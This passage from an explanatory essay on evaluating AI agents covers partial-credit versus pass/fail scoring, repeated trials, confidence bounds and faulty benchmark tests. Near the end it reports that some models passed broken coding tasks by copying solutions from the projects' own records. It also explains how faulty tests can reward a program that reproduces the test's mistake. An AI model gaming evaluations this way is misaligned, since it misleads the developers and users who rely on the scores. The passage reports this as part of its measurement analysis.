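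The two scores can also rank models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking tasks. On the conversational tasks, with Opus as the judge, Gemini had the highest average score, by 0.571 to 0.566, but Opus had the highest rate of fully completed tasks. The differences are too small to show which model is better.

*ClawForge* (2026) reports both measures for tasks that agents do by typing commands, because partial credit separates near misses from early breakdowns. Some scoring rules also account for how steps depend on one another. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), if an agent fails a step, any later step that requires it counts as failed too. An agent that books the wrong flight would get no credit for correctly emailing the booking, provided the rubric records that the email depends on the booking. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Lv and colleagues (2026) use a similar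 graph of prerequisites in training. Including these dependencies makes a rubric more like a goal model, which also records how one failure leads to another.

### Repeating the same task

A required satisfaction rate such as 95% applies to many attempts, so the closest test is to give an agent the same tasks repeatedly. The average success rate on a single try doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. For example, two agents could each succeed on 90% of attempts, but one has a 90% chance on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

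| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all of eight tries | 43% | 90% |
| Success on at least one of eight tries | Almost 100% | 90% |

The first agent is better if someone can recognise a failed attempt and safely try again. If a failure does immediate harm, both agents are equally risky on a task chosen at random, but the second agent's failures are easier to predict and avoid.

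In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the models may be more consistent on ordinary questions.

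Showing that an agent meets a high required rate takes many attempts. *Bank-World* gives each model eight tries at every task. Eight successes out of eight show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate for that task is at least 69%. Showing that it is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Pooling results from different tasks, as *Bank-World* does with 200 attempts at 25 tasks, gives an estimate of the average rate, but that average can be high even if the agent usually fails one of the tasks.

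Running an agent repeatedly on a task measures how often it succeeds but doesn't explain why it fails. The success rate reflects even obstacles that nobody listed, as long as they occur in the test environment. To decide what to fix, a developer would still need to know how often each obstacle, such as an expired password or a misread screen, makes the task fail.

### Tests that reject correct work

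A measured satisfaction rate can also be too low because the tests are wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and tests are run on the result. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of problems that models often failed, covering 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

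Those problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tests could account for most of the failures. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But a review found faults in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Some tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading. If 30% of the public tasks are faulty, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Some of these passes could be due to lucky guesses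 or to cheating, since some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records.

Pass/fail scoring makes false rejections worse, because one mistaken check fails a correct answer. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that an answer meets, a perfect answer passes a ten-criterion rubric only about 60% of the time, while its average score under partial credit is 95%. He and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors harm graded rewards more, because each error changes the score. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the judge more often rejects good work or accepts bad work.

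In training, a faulty test can teach a model to avoid the right solution. If one test in ten is wrong, a correct program earns 0 under a pass/fail reward, and a program that copies the test's mistake may earn 1. Under a pass-rate reward, the correct program still earns 0.9, which is usually above the group's average.
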